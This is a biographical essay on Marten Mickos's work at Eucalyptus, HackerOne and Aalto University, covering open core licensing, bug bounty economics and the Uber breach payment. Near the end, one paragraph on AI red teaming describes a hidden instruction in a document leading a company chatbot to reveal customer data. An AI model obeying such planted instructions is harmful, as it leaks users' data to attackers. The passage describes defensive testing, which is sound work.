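Mickos found Eucalyptus very different from MySQL AB, which he remembered as "a wild bunch", more like college dropouts. The founders of Eucalyptus had doctorates, took software seriously and had no big old company to make fun of. The staff had also started out in one place. Mickos asked them to write down every decision and send it to everybody, so that people could work from home as they had at MySQL AB.

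Programmers in large organisations often have to ask the computing department for a server and wait, even when the organisation owns hundreds. Private cloud software treats all the servers as one pool. A programmer requests a machine of a certain size, and the software finds spare capacity and starts a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer. When the programmer has finished, the capacity returns to the pool. Amazon had been selling the same service to the public since 2006 under the name EC2. Mickos compared Amazon to a coffee chain and Eucalyptus to an espresso machine for people who would rather make coffee at home.

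Eucalyptus also copied Amazon's programming interface, the set of commands that other programs use to request machines, and this was its main attraction. Suppose a games company runs an online game on Amazon. More people play in the evening, so a script counts the players and, when the existing machines can't handle them all, sends Amazon the command RunInstances. The command specifies the number of new machines, their size and the disk image to load on them, which contains the operating system and the game. At night the script sends TerminateInstances, and the company stops paying for the extra machines.

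After a year the company knows how many players to expect and decides that its own servers would be cheaper. It installs Eucalyptus on them and copies the disk image and the players' data across. It then gives the script a new address for its commands, new access keys and the new name of the image. The rest of the script can stay the same because Eucalyptus also accepts RunInstances and TerminateInstances. If the game suddenly becomes a hit, the company can use the old settings to start extra machines at Amazon. If the private cloud had used its own commands, the programmers would have had to rewrite the script and maintain two versions. A real move would be harder, because copying a lot of data takes time and the company would need a substitute for any Amazon service that Eucalyptus had not copied.

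### Open core

Eucalyptus could not support itself through dual licensing, because an organisation with a private cloud keeps the software on its own machines and does not need a commercial licence. In his letter to Kroes, Mickos had already described the market for dual licensing as small and limited in a world moving to the web and the cloud.

The company used an open core model instead, in which the main product was open source and some features were only for paying customers. This was roughly what Mickos had tried to do with MySQL's backup tools. He told the Stanford students that it was an "unpleasant truth". He said open source was by far the best way to develop software, but a company that wanted to challenge the big sellers of closed software also needed revenue. Like most open source companies, he said, Eucalyptus had concluded that it had to keep something back. He saw this as a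 way of rewarding the people who wrote the code.

Critics of open core worry about its effect on the free version, because a company that sells a feature such as encrypted backups has a reason to keep a free equivalent out of its main product, even if an outsider writes a good one. Mickos replied in 2008 that anyone could write their own add-ons, but that did not address the problem. Gregory Haase, a reader of Tkachenko's post, wanted the company to bring outside improvements into the main product rather than leave users to collect them from third parties. The argument for open core is that without it, the free version might not exist or might have far fewer programmers. That is reasonable for a company with investors to repay, but users cannot tell from it how much the company needs to hold back.

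At Stanford, Mickos talked about how to treat the critics but did not really answer them. He passed on a rule he had learned from Jonathan Schwartz, Sun's chief executive. Whatever a company does, 70% of the audience will not care, 20% will always approve and 10% will always object, but the 70% do care how the company treats the 10%. The rule is good advice about manners, but it assumes that the objectors would object to anything. That was unfair to the MySQL users who had complained about one particular plan and were satisfied when he dropped it.

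Eucalyptus began developing its software more openly with version 3.1 in 2012, as the Linux Foundation noted in an interview with Mickos that year. This would have answered some of the complaints about MySQL, since Widenius had left Sun partly because outsiders could not participate properly in development. However, an open process does not by itself make the paid features free.

### Amazon's partner

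In March 2012 Amazon signed an agreement to help Eucalyptus make its software more compatible with Amazon's and to work with it on shared customers. Several competitors had copied Amazon's interface, but only Eucalyptus had a formal agreement. The agreement was more valuable than it would have been a year or two earlier, because the industry did not know whether a company could stop others from copying an interface. Oracle was suing Google over the programming interfaces of Java, which Oracle had acquired with Sun. Mickos declined to comment on the case because he was not a lawyer.

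Amazon presumably signed because some customers would not put everything on its machines, and it preferred them to use a private cloud that worked well with its own service. Mickos told the Linux Foundation later that year that games services, telecoms equipment makers and government agencies were using Eucalyptus and Amazon's cloud together. He thought nearly everyone would eventually need such a mixture. The weakness of the arrangement was that Eucalyptus had to follow whatever Amazon did next, while Amazon had no need to do the same.

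Investors put another $30 million into the company in April. Mickos said that VMware had the only established product in the field, and that anyone who wanted an alternative had to choose among four open source projects: Eucalyptus, OpenStack, CloudStack and OpenNebula. OpenStack was the most dangerous of the three rivals. The hosting company Rackspace and the space agency NASA had started it in 2010, and many large technology companies supported it, including Hewlett-Packard. They could all build their own products on it, while Eucalyptus belonged to one small company. Mickos had admitted at Stanford that he could regard 24 companies as competitors, and that it was often hard to decide which of them really were.

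### Nokia and Hewlett-Packard

Mickos joined the board of Nokia in 2012, when its phones were losing badly to the iPhone and Android phones. In September 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft, and in April 2015 it announced that it would buy Alcatel-Lucent, a French maker of network equipment. Mickos left the board that year. He was one director among several, so we can't infer much about his own judgement from either decision.

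Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Eucalyptus in September 2014 looked odd because Eucalyptus competed with OpenStack, which Hewlett-Packard had backed. The main attraction was probably that Eucalyptus worked with Amazon's cloud. Hewlett-Packard could offer OpenStack to customers who wanted a cloud that did not depend on Amazon, and Eucalyptus to those who wanted to move work between Amazon's cloud and their own. It may also have wanted Mickos, since it put him in charge of its whole cloud business.

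Mickos left Hewlett-Packard in October 2015, about 13 months after it bought Eucalyptus. But Darrow wrote in November 2015 that Mickos had left "within a few months" of becoming its top cloud executive. Darrow may have been imprecise about the dates, or Mickos may have given up the cloud job some time before he left the company.

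## What did he do at HackerOne, and what has he done and said since?

HackerOne was three years old when Mickos took over in November 2015. In 2011 two Dutch hackers, Jobert Abma and Michiel Prins, had looked for vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could exploit) at 100 well-known technology companies. They found some at every company, but many of the companies ignored their warnings. Facebook listened, and the next year its head of product security, Alex Rice, founded HackerOne with Abma, Prins and Merijn Terheggen. The company organised bug bounties, which are rewards for outside researchers who report vulnerabilities under published rules.

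Terheggen, the first chief executive, handed the job to Mickos and stayed on to work with customers. These included Airbnb, Twitter and Yahoo, but HackerOne had very little income. Darrow reported that it let customers use its software free and took a fee of 20% of the bounties. Customers had so far paid hackers nearly $5 million, so the fees since 2012 totalled at most about $1 million, while investors had put in $34 million. This probably explains why HackerOne chose an experienced chief executive who knew little about security. Mickos planned to spend his first 90 days hiring and organising sales, according to eWeek's *HackerOne Names Open-Source Veteran Marten Mickos as CEO* (2015).

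Bill Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, made the introduction. Benchmark had backed MySQL AB and Eucalyptus and was now a lead investor in HackerOne. Mickos told eWeek that the security business had not interested him until he talked to Terheggen, and that he was surprised how quickly he got excited about it. He liked the idea of using "the intelligence of the crowd", which he knew from open source. HackerOne's customers would pay people to find bugs, which MySQL's users had done for free.

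### From report to repair

Suppose an online shop wants hackers to test its website. It publishes rules that name the systems they may attack, the methods they may use and the rewards they can expect. A hacker opens two accounts, places an order from each, and notices that the web address of each receipt ends in the order number. She logs in to the first account, types the second order's number into the address and sees the second receipt. Any customer could read any other customer's name and address this way. She stops there, because she has proved the flaw exists using only her own data, and sends the shop a report with the steps to reproduce it.

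Somebody then checks that the steps work and that nobody has reported the same flaw before, and assesses how much harm it could do. The shop decides on the reward, and HackerOne passes on the money after collecting the hacker's identity and tax forms. To fix the flaw, the shop's programmers add a check that the person asking for a receipt placed the order. The hacker may then retry the steps to confirm that the fix works.

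Checking reports is much of the work of running a bug bounty programme. Uber received 2,030 reports in the first 100 days of its public programme on HackerOne (Uber, 2016). About a fifth were duplicates, and only 161 flaws needed repair, or about one for every 13 reports. Uber paid hackers $345,120, an average of about $2,100 for each flaw it fixed, and its staff took almost 24 hours on average to first respond to a report.

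This gave HackerOne another source of revenue besides its 20% fee. A customer could run its own programme or pay HackerOne to check the reports and pass on only the valid ones. By 2024 the company also sold code audits and penetration tests, in which selected testers attack a system for an agreed period.

### Growth and the Pentagon

HackerOne's customers had paid more than $14 million in bounties by February 2017, as Fortune (2017) reported, and more than $230 million by December 2022. Investors put in $40 million in 2017, $36 million in 2019 and, according to GeekWire, $49 million in 2022. If its fee had stayed at 20%, HackerOne would have earned about $43 million from the bounties paid between February 2017 and December 2022. That is much less than the $125 million it raised under Mickos, so it clearly needed the other services.

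His most useful customer was the US Department of Defense. In spring 2016 it ran "Hack the Pentagon", which invited vetted hackers to attack some of its public websites for 24 days. The Army and the Air Force then held their own contests. Mickos described most of the results to a Senate subcommittee, and the hearing is printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs* (2019).

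| Programme | Hackers | Valid vulnerabilities | Bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, April–May 2016 | more than 250 sent reports | 138 | over $70,000 |
| Hack the Army, November–December 2016 | 371 registered | 118 | about $100,000 |
| Hack the Air Force, 2017 | nearly 300 registered | 207 | over $130,000 |

The first report to the Air Force arrived in under a minute, and a 17-year-old from Chicago earned the most, with 30 finds. Defence secretary Ash Carter said the Pentagon pilot cost $150,000 and that a normal outside audit would have cost more than $1 million. He was comparing an actual bill with an estimate, though the saving was probably real. An audit firm would also have worked through the systems methodically, while hackers look wherever they like.

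By February 2018 the department had fixed more than 3,600 vulnerabilities. The three contests in the table account for only 463 of them. Most of the rest came through a permanent disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders can report flaws but offers no payment. This is good evidence that outsiders find flaws the department's own staff had missed, but weaker evidence for bounties, since most of the help was unpaid.

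### The case for outside hackers

Mickos told the senators that hackers were "truly the immune system of the internet". He argued that a company's own testers and automatic scanners were good at finding predictable flaws, but that a large and varied crowd would also find unpredictable ones. Hackers approach a system from the outside, as criminals do, and the company pays mainly for results. The average bounty was about $500, and he said no other method had produced similar results so cheaply.

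He also claimed that, mathematically, the share of vulnerabilities found would approach 100% with more attempts. Suppose each hacker has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw. The chance of it going unnoticed is 37% after 100 hackers have looked and below 1% after 500. The calculation assumes that the hackers search independently, that all of them can reach the flaw and that the software stays the same. In practice, many hackers try the same tricks, outsiders cannot see most internal systems, and updates introduce new flaws.

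Senator Richard Blumenthal raised a different problem at the hearing. He cited a claim by the Online Trust Alliance, an industry group, that 93% of breaches in 2017 resulted from poor security practices, such as failing to install updates or train staff, rather than from software vulnerabilities. A bounty can help with some of these, because an outsider may notice a server that nobody has updated, but it does little about an employee who gives a password to a stranger.

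The best-informed critic was Katie Moussouris, who testified alongside Mickos before the Senate Commerce Committee. She had set up Microsoft's first bounties, advised the Defense Department before Hack the Pentagon and worked as HackerOne's policy chief. She said bounties were drawing people into hunting for bugs without producing enough people to fix them. She wanted more teaching of secure programming, and fewer bills ordering another agency to hold a bounty before anyone had checked that it could handle the reports. Her own firm sold advice on this, but the argument is sound, because a hundred reports are of little use to an agency with two programmers and create a list of known security holes.

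Mickos agreed with her about design, and a month after the hearing he called for security "designed into products, not applied on top of them" in a conference talk, *Security is Everyone's Responsibility* (Mickos, 2018). Bounties can help with that if a company learns from the bugs reported. Uber's security chief, John Flynn, testified that his engineers kept improving their tools so that programmers would not write the same kinds of bug again. But a company can also pay $500 for each bug and change nothing else, and its bounty programme may look just as successful.

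Critics also complain about pay. Hackers work without a wage, and usually only the first to report a flaw gets the reward. In the Air Force contest, just over 50 of nearly 300 registered hackers earned anything. The Pentagon pilot paid an average of about $300 per hacker who sent a report. Mickos answered that money was the fourth most common motive in HackerOne's survey of more than 1,000 hackers, after learning, challenge and fun. The survey covered people who had already accepted the terms, so it missed anyone who had left because of them. Still, $500 is worth more to a student in a poor country than to an engineer in San Francisco, and for some young hackers a bounty was the start of a career.

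Another objection is to the secrecy of HackerOne's programmes. Most customers began with private ones, which hackers could join only by invitation and which commonly forbade them to discuss their finds without permission. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw is open, because publishing it would help attackers. But if a company pays for a report and then delays the repair, the hacker cannot warn the public without breaking the rules, and the company has lost its main reason to hurry.

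### Uber's $100,000

In October 2016 two intruders found a key to Uber's Amazon storage in one of the company's private code repositories. They used it to copy backup files on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers. In November one of them wrote to Uber and demanded a six-figure sum. Uber closed the hole within a day and in December paid the pair $100,000 through HackerOne. It also identified them and had them sign assurances that they had destroyed the data.

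The public did not learn of the breach until 21 November 2017, when Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, revealed it. The payment was nearly 50 times the average paid for a flaw in the programme's first 100 days. A former HackerOne executive, quoted by Firstpost, said it would be an "all-time record". HackerOne hosted Uber's programme but did not manage it, as Korosec (2017) also noted. It had no say in whether a payment was appropriate or how large it should be.

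Mickos said in December 2017 that he could not discuss a customer's programme, but that HackerOne received identifying information whenever it processed an award. At the Senate hearing on 6 February 2018, he again declined to discuss much of the case, citing legal proceedings. He said HackerOne was cooperating with them.

Blumenthal called the payment a ransom and "almost a form of obstruction of justice". Flynn admitted that a bounty programme was the wrong way to deal with extortion, though he said using it had helped Uber identify the intruders. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Flynn's superior at the time of the breach, of obstruction and of concealing a crime.

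The case contradicted part of Mickos's written testimony. He had told the senators that bounty platforms "offer no benefit to someone with criminal intent" and that criminals therefore went elsewhere. In December 2016, 14 months before the hearing, two people who had stolen data and demanded money had received $100,000 through his platform. His remark about identities was better supported, since HackerOne's paperwork makes it hard for criminals to stay anonymous, but identifying them offers no protection if the customer who learns their names keeps them from the police.

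Mickos used the hearing mainly to ask for changes in the law. Nextgov's *Lawmakers probe bug bounty payouts* (2018) reported that he wanted Congress to reform the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1984 law against unauthorised access to computers. He proposed removing criminal penalties for actions that do no harm, so that people who report flaws in good faith need not fear prosecution. He also asked Congress to set a single national law on when companies must disclose a breach, and to encourage every company to publish a way to report vulnerabilities. Moussouris said that in 2015, 94% of the world's 2,000 largest companies had no published way to do so.

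Harm is a difficult test to apply. Uber had found no sign that anyone had misused its data, so the two intruders could have claimed that they did none. Moussouris described a clearer test from the Justice Department's 2017 guidance, which advises companies to tell hackers to use test accounts where they can and to do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists. The hacker with the two receipts easily passes this test, but the people who copied Uber's backup files fail it.

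### Trouble in 2022 and 2023

The next public dispute was over sanctions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, HackerOne stopped payments to hackers in Russia and Belarus, but it also held up payments to Ukrainians and had to apologise. Mickos wrote on Twitter that rewards owed to hackers in sanctioned regions would go to UNICEF. Hackers objected that he was giving away their money, and he corrected himself, saying the company would donate a reward only if the hacker asked it to.

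In July 2022 HackerOne disclosed that it had fired an employee for stealing hackers' reports. The employee had read them on the platform, then reported the same flaws to customers under another name to collect bounties. HackerOne identified the employee within about a day of a customer's complaint. The theft was small but damaging, because customers have to trust HackerOne's staff with descriptions of unfixed flaws.

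Mickos cut up to 12% of the staff in August 2023, a year and a half after the $49 million round.

### AI and the handover

By 2024 HackerOne was also selling AI red teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find security flaws or harmful behaviour before others do. A tester might hide an instruction in a document, ask a company's chatbot to summarise the document, and see whether the chatbot follows the instruction and reveals customers' data. The results are harder to judge than an ordinary bug report, because the same attack may fail nine times and work on the tenth. The chatbot's makers can also seldom fix the flaw by correcting a line of code.

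HackerOne (2024) claimed combined growth of 200% in a year for penetration testing and AI red teaming, but gave no starting figure, so the AI part may have been small. The claim came in a press release about Mickos's successor, and Mickos's statement in it did not mention AI. When he joined in 2015, he told eWeek that machines would never detect certain types of flaw and that people create bugs "that only human beings can find". That prediction now looks wrong, since AI models find vulnerabilities by the thousand, including many that people had missed.

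Mickos announced in May 2024 that he planned to step down. On 3 September HackerOne named Kara Sprague, the chief product officer of the software company F5, to succeed him, and she started on 4 November. Mickos stayed on as an adviser and called her appointment "phenomenal news". Gurley, who had introduced him to the company nine years earlier and now sat on its board, said the best companies were increasingly looking for leaders with a background in products. HackerOne had hired Mickos when it needed sales, so the board may have thought it now needed different skills.

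### Back to school

Mickos now coaches other chief executives. On Bluesky, Mickos (2025) describes himself as "CEO in the service of AI startup CEOs". He discussed his coaching on *The Hired CEO with Founder Mode*, an episode of The Eric Ries Show podcast that also covered his "contrast framework" for making complex decisions.

In 2025 he went back to his old university to help set up the Aalto Founder School, which opened that autumn. In Aalto University's *Aalto Founder School launches in September*, he explains that he considers successful growth companies Finland's strongest asset and wants more of them to come from Aalto. The school offers monthly public talks, courses open to all Aalto students, and a coaching programme for a few of the most promising. Mickos leads the courses with Maija Renko, a professor of entrepreneurship.

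The school looks for students who have ambition but no idea or team yet. Its manager, Kasper Suomalainen, said in *Building Founder School from the Start* (Kovalonoks, 2026) that one measure of success would be how many students go on to found companies with €100 million in annual revenue. That will take many years to judge. He also said that students from all six of Aalto's schools were taking part and found the coaching programme very challenging.

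One of the new courses uses AI heavily. According to Aalto University's *Take your first steps as a founder*, students spend six weeks developing a business idea and use AI to research the market, build prototypes and rehearse a negotiation with a co-founder. The lecturer responsible is Antti Lähtevänoja, so the course design may not reflect Mickos's own opinions about AI.

Mickos launched a book in Finnish on the Aalto campus in November 2025, with a public conversation about leadership and growth. He also posted about AI nearly every day that month, mostly sharing links to other people's articles with a sentence quoted from each. In a comment of his own about the finances of two AI companies, he wrote, "OpenAI thinks it's now or never. Anthropic thinks it's a long obstacle course." He added that both were acting rationally within their beliefs, but did not say which he thought was right.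 A company that expects the race to end soon has good reason to spend everything now, while one that expects a long race has good reason to reach a profit early.
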